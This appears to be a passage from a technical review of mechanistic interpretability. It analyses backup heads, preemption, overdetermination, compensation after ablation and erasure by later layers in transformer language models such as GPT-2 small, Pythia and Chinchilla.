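Removing a head means setting what it writes to zero. If we remove A, the output stays at 1 in both networks, because B still writes 1 in the capped network and changes from 0 to 1 in the standby network. Removing B from the standby network doesn't change the output, because B was already writing 0. In both networks, the output falls to 0 only when we remove both heads. The table also includes a network in which each head writes 0.5 and nothing caps the sum.

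| Network | Output, nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | What A and B write in the unaltered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped (duplicates) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Standby (main head and backup) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Additive (partial contributors) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The capped and standby networks give identical outputs under every combination of removals. Someone who records only those outputs therefore cannot tell duplicates from a main head and its backup, even by repeating the test, but the two networks differ in the last column.

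Hall's definition of production gives the same results as that column. In the capped network, a run in which only A writes can serve as a blueprint for the actual run, and a run in which only B writes can too, so both heads are producers. In the standby network, a blueprint for B would require B to write 1, but B wrote 0, so it is not a producer.

You can't tell a backup from an irrelevant head in the unaltered run, though, since both write 0. The best procedure is to remove A and then read what B writes. In the standby network B's output rises from 0 to 1, and in the capped network it stays at 1.

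Mueller writes that when one component preempts another, simple ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup. In the standby network, it misses both, because removing A does not reduce performance. His description fits a backup that restores only part of the lost performance.

Backups in real models may also be partly active in the unaltered run. We can model this by letting B write $1 - ka$, where $k$ measures how strongly A suppresses B. Setting $k = 1$ gives the standby network, and setting $k = 0$ makes the heads contribute independently. If $k = 0.8$, A writes 1 and B writes 0.2 in the unaltered run, so the output is 1.2. Removing A raises B to 1 and leaves an output of 1, and removing B also leaves an output of 1. Either removal lowers the output by 0.2, so ablation ranks the heads as equals, although A supplied five times as much as B.

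### How Wang and colleagues found the heads

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and the right answer was always the name that occurred only once. They used path patching from each head to the logits to find the heads that act directly on the answer, taking replacement values from matching sentences that had three unrelated names.

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Replacing the signals from 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 lowered the right name's lead the most. Wang and colleagues then found, on 500 prompts, that the more these heads attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote it, with a correlation above 0.81. This correlation supports production as well as dependence, because it concerns what the heads read and wrote in unaltered runs.

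Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together to check for copies they had missed. They replaced the heads' outputs with an average over sentences from the same template, which preserved the grammar but not the names. When the lead fell by only 5%, they repeated the path patching without the name movers and found that a different group of heads now had the largest direct effects. They kept eight of these that had no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary.

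They also looked at what the eight had been doing before the removal:

| Heads | Behaviour in the unaltered run |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attended to the names and copied them much as the name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copied both |
| 11.2 | Attended more to the first "John", and mainly copied that |
| 9.7 | Attended to the second "John", and wrote against it |

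All of these heads were active. Whether they count as backups in the sense of the standby network depends on whether the name movers were suppressing them and how much they were already contributing to the output "Mary".

### Do the name movers switch the backups off?

Mueller cites these backup heads as an example of preemption already found in language models. He illustrates preemption with Suzy's rock reaching the bottle before Billy's. That is late preemption, in which the effect itself stops the backup. This cannot happen while a transformer computes a single token, because the logits are computed after every layer has finished. A backup head can be suppressed only by something in the residual stream when the head reads from it. The right comparison is early preemption, in which the main cause sends a signal that blocks the backup.

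Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, could not have received such a signal. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them adds to it, so these two cannot respond to 9.6 or 9.9, and 10.0 is in a later layer. They write exactly the same vector whether the name movers are there or not. This follows from the layer equation, though Wang and colleagues do not mention it. For the same reason, the four backups in layer 10 can respond to 9.6 and 9.9 but not to 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to all three.

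Wang and colleagues chose heads by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much that effect had grown, so the list could include heads that contribute steadily and can't respond to the removal. Such a head's measured contribution may still rise, because removing the name movers changes the final normalisation factor. Rushing and Nanda identify this change as a source of compensation that needs no backup head. The layer argument also fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that head 9.0 has about the same effect with and without the name movers.

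For other backups there is good evidence of a switch. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used the weights to calculate what a name mover writes after reading a given name, then fed that through the matrices that later heads use to decide where to attend. When a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name. If we remove the name movers, the backups attend more to "Mary" and so copy it more strongly. This is very close to Hall's diagram of early preemption.

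The "Mary" direction in the name movers' output does not seem to be what keeps most backup heads from copying the name. McDougall and colleagues split that output into the part that points in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" and the part that contains everything else. They then changed the queries of later heads as if the name movers had written only the second part. If the "Mary" direction had been suppressing the backups, they should have started copying the name, but most of them hardly changed.

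So the signal that suppresses the backups is mostly different from the one that raises the answer, although the same heads write both. McDougall and colleagues could not say what the rest of the suppressing signal contains. Tracing only the "Mary" direction would correctly identify the name movers as producers of the answer but would miss most of their effect on the backups. The evidence for the switch comes from one task in one small model and covers the backups as a group, so it doesn't establish that each of them works this way.

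### How silent are the backups?

In the standby network, the backup writes nothing until the main head fails. Wang and colleagues report that the heads that took over were already raising the correct name's lead slightly before the removal. For head 10.2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured growth from 0.05 to 0.31 logits. In the toy network's terms, this would make $k$ about 0.84, so head 10.2 is mostly a backup and partly a contributor.

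Head 11.2 fits preemption in a different way. It was active in the unaltered run, but it mainly promoted "John". It contributed little or nothing to "Mary" until the name movers were removed.

The table applies the definitions to the heads for which there is enough evidence. Wang and colleagues do not sort them like this.

| Heads | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | Copied "Mary" in the unaltered run and had the largest direct effects on the lead | Producers of the lead, each supplying part of it |
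| 10.2 | Copied both names, and had about six times the effect once the name movers were gone | Backup, only partly held back |
| 11.2 | Mainly copied "John", then supported "Mary" after the removal | Backup |
| 9.0 | Copied "Mary" and cannot respond to the name movers | Partial contributor |
| 10.1, 10.10 | Copied "Mary", and had about the same effect with and without the name movers | Probably partial contributors |
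| 9.7 | Wrote against "John" and cannot respond to the name movers | Partial contributor to the lead, but not a source of "Mary" |

The remaining two heads, 10.6 and 11.9, are harder to classify without knowing how much their contributions grow. Mueller's claim therefore holds to varying degrees for some of the heads called backups and fails for at least two of them.

The backups also do not account for all the compensation behind the 5% figure. McDougall and colleagues recorded what each later head contributed to the lead before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$), and calculated each head's share of the total change:

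$$\text{share of } c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two heads that write against the correct name had a combined share of 39%, because there was less for them to write against. Much of the apparent compensation by backup heads therefore comes from these two heads opposing the correct name less.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers compensated for ablated ones in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this kind of compensation, though it may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

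### What would count as a duplicate

True duplicates are harder to find than backups. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model, and suspected that contributions to the same effect usually add up.

Apart from normalisation, a logit is a sum with no maximum, so we should expect heads that write directly to the output to add to each other's effects rather than duplicate them. Duplicates require a limit on the combined effect, like the cap in the toy network. In Mueller's example, two neurons each drive a third close to its upper limit, so when one is already active, the other adds almost nothing. An attention weight cannot exceed one, so two signals that both direct a head to "Mary" could also duplicate each other.

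Our choice of effect introduces another cap. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 1 below the logit for "John" when heads A and B are both absent, and each head adds 4 to the difference in favor of "Mary".

| Effect | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "Mary" in logits | 7 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability of "Mary" if only these two names are possible | 99.9% | 95% | 95% | 27% |
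| Name with the higher score | Mary | Mary | Mary | John |

The two heads are partial contributors to the lead but duplicates with respect to which name wins, since both supplied "Mary" and either would have been enough. For the probability, they are somewhere between partial contributors and duplicates. The network is the same in every row, so asking whether two heads are duplicates makes sense only for a specified effect.

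This suggests that overdetermined answers may be fairly common in confident models, even if overdetermined logits are rare. The name movers are a plausible example. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' insertion test, the output of head 9.9 alone raised the right name's lead by 2.575 logits, which would often be enough to decide between two names.

To show that A and B overdetermine an effect, a researcher has to establish three things about the same run:

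1. Both A and B supplied the signal in the unaltered run.
2. The effect survives the removal of either one, but not of both.
3. When one is removed, neither the other nor any third component writes more to make up for it.

Without the third condition, a partly active backup could be mistaken for a duplicate. Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 meet the first condition and come close to meeting the second, since removing either has little effect but removing both has a clear effect. They don't meet the third, because the backups respond to the loss of 9.9. Head 10.0 may also respond to that loss, since Wang and colleagues note that later name movers depend on earlier ones.

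### The search for duplicates since 2024

The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are the strongest candidates. They describe these connections as linking "multiple backup paths for the same function", but their evidence fits duplicates at least as well, since a silent backup would fail their insertion search. However, the search keeps any connection whose insertion changes the output enough, even if it doesn't fully restore the answer, so a partly active backup could get the same label.

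Chen and colleagues also prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour must include every connection into an AND gate or an ADDER, but only one connection into each OR gate. A method that favours small circuits will therefore discard all but one of a set of duplicates, which helps explain why duplicates rarely appear in published circuits. Their absence from such a circuit is not evidence that the model lacks them.

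Wang and colleagues had already designed a test for this kind of omission, using the example of two identical circuits joined by an OR. Let $F$ be the average lead of the right name, $M$ the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $K$ any set of components within it. If $C$ leaves nothing out, then removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model alike, so the following score should be small for every $K$:

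$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

The score was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit of 26 heads must therefore leave out components that matter once certain others are removed. The test can't show whether those components were already supplying the same signal or only began to after the removal. Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of the sets.

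More recent papers find that different circuits can do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses the term strong non-uniqueness for cases where two circuits share few connections but each reproduces the model's performance on the task with the rest of the network removed. The standby network would meet that standard, since A and B each give 1 alone, even though B wrote nothing in the unaltered run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces such differences to pruning programs that must choose between redundant pathways, and says that the situation "resembles overdetermination", though it resembles preemption just as much.

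The most thorough test of subsets so far looks at MLP neurons instead of heads. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families questions that take two steps to answer. To reach the answer "Scar" in one example, the model first has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they take when the model is asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here "Simba", to the final one. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference alone.

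If replacing either subset is enough to lose "Scar", then "Scar" depended on both. This is nearly the opposite of overdetermination. With duplicates, the answer would have survived either replacement alone and been lost only if both were replaced. When Yavuz replaced all 12 neurons, the result was overdetermined, because replacing either subset would have been enough to put "Simba" ahead. But this overdetermination occurred in an altered run and doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answer.

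Yavuz's other measurements support Mueller's suspicion that effects mostly add. Summing the effects of single neurons accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. On average, subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects, whereas a pair of duplicates would have more. Separate subsets that reversed the preference were also more common when the original lead was below 4 logits (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13). Partial contributors would produce this pattern, because fewer of them are needed to eliminate a small lead. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

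These results are not evidence that duplicates are rare, because the selection probably excluded them. Yavuz chose six neurons by their measured effect when replaced alone, and six more by an estimate of that effect based on how the output responds to small changes in the neuron. In the ideal case, a duplicate scores zero on both. For example, if two neurons each push a third well past its upper limit, removing or slightly changing just one of them doesn't change the third's output.

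Additive effects don't prove production either. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right option's lead by 27%, and the neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly their combined effect. Partial contributors would show the same pattern under ablation. But giving these neurons the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same whatever the question. The lead depended on them, but they can hardly have supplied the information about which capital was right.

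*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports joint ablations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on data from individual cells. Removing two related features together produced 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three produced 59%. The paper concludes that each feature independently holds enough information about its biological pathway. If that were strictly true, removing one feature should have had almost no effect while the others remained, and removing them together should have had a larger effect than the sum.

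## MLP layers that compensate or cancel

Ablating an attention layer also changes what later MLP layers write. In factual recall, these changes can make up most of the compensation, and they are mostly MLP layers cancelling less than before. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each of their 1,209 prompts combined a subject with a relation, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

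They compared two numbers for every attention layer and MLP layer at the last token. One was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the token the model favoured most. The other was the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its value on other prompts. They expected the ablation to lower the logit by at least the direct contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. But in most layers the two numbers were only weakly correlated, and on most prompts the direct contribution was larger than the ablation effect. The two numbers agreed well only in the last layers, where few or no later layers remain to respond.

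To find the reason, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured every later layer's direct contribution. In their two examples, ablating an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the favoured token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

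They then added up these changes for every ablation on every prompt. If $\mathrm{DC}_l$ is the direct contribution of layer $l$, the compensation is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{l \,\text{later}} \left( \mathrm{DC}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DC}_l^{\text{original}} \right)$$

where the sum covers all later attention and MLP layers. For ablations of attention layer 23, a straight line relating compensation to the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation across prompts. This shows that the compensation was predictable, not that it was nearly complete. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would account for all of the variation. The slope of the line shows how much the later layers restored. It was below one for every layer after 13, and in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit.

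When an early layer was ablated, later attention layers accounted for much of the response. When attention layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that cancelled less. The 92% figure is therefore mainly evidence of weaker cancellation, and only weak evidence that the model has backups for attention layer 23.

### Three sources of one small effect

Suppose a layer directly contributes 1.0 to a logit of 10. With McGrath and colleagues' sign convention, the direct effect of ablating the layer is −1.0. If later changes restore 0.7, the total effect is

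$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE} + \mathrm{CE} = -1.0 + 0.7 = -0.3$$

The missing 0.7 can come from another pathway taking over, weaker erasure, or the normalisation factor. In this made-up example, each contribution uses its own run's normalisation factor, and the arrows point from the original run to the ablated one.

| Source of the 0.7 | Ablated layer | Component that responds | All other contributions | Logit |
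|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another pathway takes over | 1.0 → 0 | 0 → 0.7 | 9.0 → 9.0 | 10.0 → 9.7 |
| Erasure weakens | 1.0 → 0 | −0.7 → 0 | 9.7 → 9.7 | 10.0 → 9.7 |
| Normalisation rescales the rest | 1.0 → 0 | None | 9.0 → 9.7 | 10.0 → 9.7 |

If a backup pathway takes over when a layer is ablated, this is preemption. The layer supplied 1.0 in the original run and the backup pathway supplied nothing, so the effect of ablating the layer is smaller than what the layer produced.

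In erasure, by contrast, a later component cancelled 0.7 of the layer's 1.0 in the original run, so only 0.3 reached the output. Removing the layer leaves nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by exactly 0.3. The ablation therefore correctly measures the layer's net contribution, which the direct contribution of 1.0 overstates. "Self-repair" is a misleading name for this case because it suggests a second source of the answer, when the later component never supplied any of it.

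With normalisation, the last step divides the stream by a number about 7% smaller after the ablation, which raises the remaining 9.0 to 9.7. The ablated layer had contributed its full 1.0, and no other component replaced that contribution.

The total effect alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. One way to separate them is to measure what every later component contributes in both runs, using the original normalisation factor throughout, and attribute any remaining change to normalisation. In real networks the three sources usually occur together.

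### How large and how regular they are

Rushing and Nanda made this split for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found many heads, even in the last layer, whose removal lowered the correct token's logit by less than their direct contribution. Pythia models run attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads.

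For such a head, if $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left( \frac{S}{S'} - 1 \right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \, \Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. The 2% change in the factor offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's part.

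Rushing and Nanda suggest that the factor tends to shrink because a head with a large contribution usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the stream. They checked one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The factor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation, and on 90.66% when the replacement came from other text. Across many layers of several models, they estimate that normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% before averaging because some values were enormous, and they recommend treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

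They also looked inside the final MLP layer of four models and found that a few neurons often did much of the compensating. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer. When they ablated head 30.8, the single neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens they examined. Many of the top neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as in the erasure row of the table. But the neurons that compensated most varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also shifted slightly, in both directions, and many of these shifts cancelled out.

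Compensation also varied so much between tokens that, for heads 20.14 and 23.1 of Pythia-410M, a head's contribution on a token did not clearly predict the loss from ablating it there. Compensation for single heads was as irregular as for whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that McGrath and colleagues found weak correlations because ablating a whole layer is such a drastic change. The close fit at layer 23 may partly reflect the prompts, which were all short factual statements, whereas a head does many different things on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation.

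### Why a network would compensate at all

Models have spare capacity to compensate for ablated layers, which is odd because no one ablates layers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can work without them.

Rushing and Nanda instead favour the iterative inference hypothesis, on which the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains. Several heads could then do the same job. The first to act would also write a signal that the job is done, and if an ablation removed that head, the signal would be missing and the next head would do the job. This would make preemption part of the network's normal operation. In support, they found that head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less when they added three times its own output to its input. But some basic heads, such as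 those that copy information from the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that neither emergency repair nor spare capacity is necessary. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short factual statements were true, and found that one or two MLP neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured how the effects of later components changed. The effects changed roughly linearly, whereas the effect of a component that responds only to failure should have stayed flat until the signal fell below some level and then jumped. Of 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

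Such a response can be both weaker erasure and a takeover. Let an earlier neuron contribute $a$ and a later one contribute

$$b = 0.4 - a$$

When $a$ is 1, the later neuron's contribution $b$ is −0.6, and the two sum to 0.4. When we set $a$ to 0, $b$ rises to 0.4 and the sum is unchanged. The first 0.6 of that rise removes the cancellation, and the last 0.4 is new support for the answer, although the same rule determines $b$ throughout. The later neuron was not a producer in the unaltered run because its contribution counted against the answer. A component that is already active can therefore act as a backup, but it still supplies something in the altered run that it did not supply in the original one.

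Ahmad and colleagues' account may also explain part of the irregularity. Suppose we rescale a neuron's activation so that 1 is its normal value on a true statement, −1 is its value on the false counterpart, and 0 is the midpoint. If the raw activations are 6 and 2, setting the raw activation to zero puts the neuron at −2 on this scale, a move of 3 units. If they are 6 and 5, the same ablation puts it at −11, a move of 12 units. The responses would therefore vary even if the network followed a simple rule.

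The response is linear only between −1 and 1, and it flattens below −1. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and they chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth. They show that one kind of compensation is regular, but other kinds may not be.

### Compensation in newer and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured what restored the lead. "Suppressor heads" write against the right name, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do in GPT-2 small. A negative number in the last column means that the lead grew.

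| Model | Contribution removed | Restored by suppressor heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLP layers | Restored by normalisation | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
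| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Compensation restored the entire loss in the three smaller models and about a third of it in the two largest. The 6.9B model is almost the same size as the Chinchilla model, in which compensation restored about 70%, so the 70% figure does not hold for models of this size in general. The tasks and ablations differ, and each row comes from a single training run, so chance differences between models could account for some of the pattern.

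MLP layers restored about a tenth of the loss at most, and in the 1B model they made it slightly worse. In factual recall, by contrast, MLP layers did nearly all the compensating after ablations of layer 23. The difference may be because copying a name from the prompt relies mainly on attention heads.

However, a small total can hide large changes in opposite directions. In the 12B model, the other heads restored only 0.07 logits in total. When Gupta and colleagues took the heads whose changes had raised the lead most and held them at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.30. They did not repeat this test for MLP layers, so the MLP column could hide similar opposing changes.

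Normalisation offset between 1% and 15% of the loss, well below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. Part of this gap is expected, since rescaling acts in proportion to the measured score. These models favoured one name over another by only 4 or 5 logits, and the logit of a correct token can be much larger. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in their audit of the true-or-false task.

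The general finding that later components offset part of a loss has therefore held up in newer models. Gupta and colleagues also observed it in Llama 3.1 8B, and Gong and colleagues found heads that helped complete partial circuits in eight models other than GPT-2. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data, reports similar recoveries after skipping a layer, though usually not after skipping an early one. The finding that some components oppose a signal, and oppose it less once it weakens, also held up in the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested. None of these experiments repeats the measurements behind the 92% and 70% figures.

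### Compressed weights and corrupted prompts

Compensation doesn't require removing a head outright. This matters because zero ablation puts a network in a state it would never reach by itself, so compensation seen under it might be a side effect of the method. Gupta and colleagues instead rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, though they made the rounding deliberately crude. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the lead fell by only 0.54.

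Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then overwrote some of the numbers. To see where the damage mattered, they restored the original activations at one position at a time. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an intact position had the larger effect. The larger language models showed the same shift.

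The small transformers had no MLP layers and were trained only on clean sequences, so this kind of recovery requires neither MLP layers nor training on damaged prompts. Garg and Beck treat it as related to compensation after an ablation but distinct from it. One difference is in what produces the correct answer. In a sequence that goes up by two, every gap between neighbouring numbers gives the step, so the prompt contains this information more than once. When a model continues correctly after losing some of the numbers, the remaining ones may have been enough, without a silent backup component taking over.

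### Parallel MLP pathways for one fact

Like two attention heads, two MLP layers that both raise the logit of "baseball" could be duplicates, a main layer and its backup, or partial contributors. In an early test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small kept working when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of them were. That result fits each of these arrangements. McGrath and colleagues' results are more informative because they show what the MLP layers wrote before and after an ablation. Many of the late layers that compensated had already been lowering the favoured token's logit, so they were erasers rather than duplicates or backups for the fact. The ablated layers were attention layers, however, so the results leave open how MLP layers compensate for each other.

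Ahmad and colleagues tested this more closely with a true-or-false task. In three of the four models, two MLP neurons in different layers carried most of the verdict that the researchers could trace. Replacing either neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement weakened the verdict, so neither was an idle backup or a perfect duplicate. Disturbing both neurons together made the later components that oppose the signal respond more than disturbing either one alone. For small disturbances, the joint response was larger than the sum of the separate ones. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the other neuron still carrying part of the signal when only one is disturbed.

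By the definitions used for attention heads, these neurons are partial contributors with overlapping signals, though Ahmad and colleagues do not classify them this way. The larger joint response is in later components, not in the verdict itself. The classification agrees with Yavuz's experiments on two-step questions, where the effects of MLP neurons were mostly additive. But both studies selected neurons that made a difference when changed alone, which tends to exclude duplicates and silent backups.

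To classify whole MLP layers, as with heads, a researcher would have to combine single and joint ablations with readings of what each layer writes. McGrath and colleagues point out that they would need multiple ablations even to learn whether the attention layer that takes over replaces everything the ablated layer wrote or only its effect on the logit. Gong and colleagues tested their method only on heads, but it works for any component that adds a vector to the stream, so a researcher could also use it to search for silent MLP backups.

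### Signals that are written and then erased

McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure has the same form as their model of self-repair, but with a later component that always cancels the earlier one:

$$y = x + f(x), \qquad f(x) = -x$$

Here $y$ is zero whatever $x$ is, so the total effect of changing $x$ is also zero. Nothing from $x$ is left in $y$, whereas in the self-repair version all of $y$ came from $x$ in the unaltered run.

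Suppose an attention layer writes a vector whose direct contribution to "baseball" is 1.0, and the next MLP layer reads it and writes its exact negative, which contributes −1.0. A signal passed from the attention layer to the MLP layer, but the vector was cancelled before the last step. By the criterion that a signal must still be in the stream when something reads it, the attention layer helped produce the erasure but not the answer.

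The network computes the logits from the final stream, which is the sum of everything the components wrote, so two terms that cancel have no influence on the logits. One could object that both terms are still in the sum, and a graph of contributions would correctly show both routes. This disagreement resembles the one about Hall's AND gate, where the answer depends on whether the description includes the inner parts. At the level of the final stream, the erased signal produced none of the answer. A large direct contribution is therefore good evidence of production only once a researcher has checked that later components did not cancel it.

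Timing also matters, because a head may copy the vector to another position before the MLP layer erases it. The signal may still reach the answer from there. If it does, the attention layer helped produce the answer even though the MLP layer cancelled its direct contribution.

Cancellation of this kind may be very common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the outputs of successive layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without any ablation. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly cancel the output of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means no relation). GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. MLP layers seem to do most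 of the correcting, since their outputs opposed those of both the previous MLP layer and the attention layer before them, while attention layers tended to reinforce one another.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output up or down and measured how the next layer responded. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled, and often wrote in the direction of the missing output when it was removed, which would appear as compensation in an ablation. The correction was also selective, fully reversing some of the directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly and reinforcing others by about half.

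They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the first layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the second might remove the wrong ones. They have not tested this hypothesis. If it is right, a removed feature that only the second layer read produces nothing further, even though it would be visible to anyone who examined only the first layer's output.

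## Components that matter without carrying the answer

An erased signal can make a large direct contribution without producing any of the answer. By contrast, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small have little direct effect on the lead of "Mary" over "John", but the model can hardly do the task without them. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, after the subject of the second clause, "John". They work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

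### Finding the S-inhibition heads

After Wang and colleagues found the name movers, they asked what those heads depended on. An earlier component could act on a name mover's values, keys or query. They set aside the values because name movers seem to copy whatever name they read, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. They then patched the path from every head to the name movers' queries at the last word. Patching four of the heads clearly lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John". When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

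With only the circuit's 26 heads working and everything else in the attention layers held at average values, the right name leads by about 3.10 logits. Removing the four S-inhibition heads cuts that lead to 0.24. Each of the four does part of the steering, but none can do it alone. Restoring only 8.10 raises the lead to 1.01, only 7.9 to 0.92, only 8.6 to 0.86, and only 7.3 to 0.43.

On average, the four heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". They carry two signals from there to the last word. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal marks where that name first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from altered sentences into runs on the original ones. Swapping the first two names inverts the position signal, and using unrelated names makes the token signal useless. The table gives the resulting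 lead of "Mary" in logits.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of 7% of the original lead:

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows.

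The 2.45 result is the best evidence that these heads don't have to carry the answer. The inserted outputs came from a sentence about other people, so they could not have contained "Mary", yet the model still favored "Mary" by a wide margin. When both signals were inverted, the name movers read and copied "John" instead, almost as strongly.

The mechanism also suggests that repeating both names could cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, which should make it harder for GPT-2 small to identify which name to avoid. The average lead fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand why the prompts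 work.

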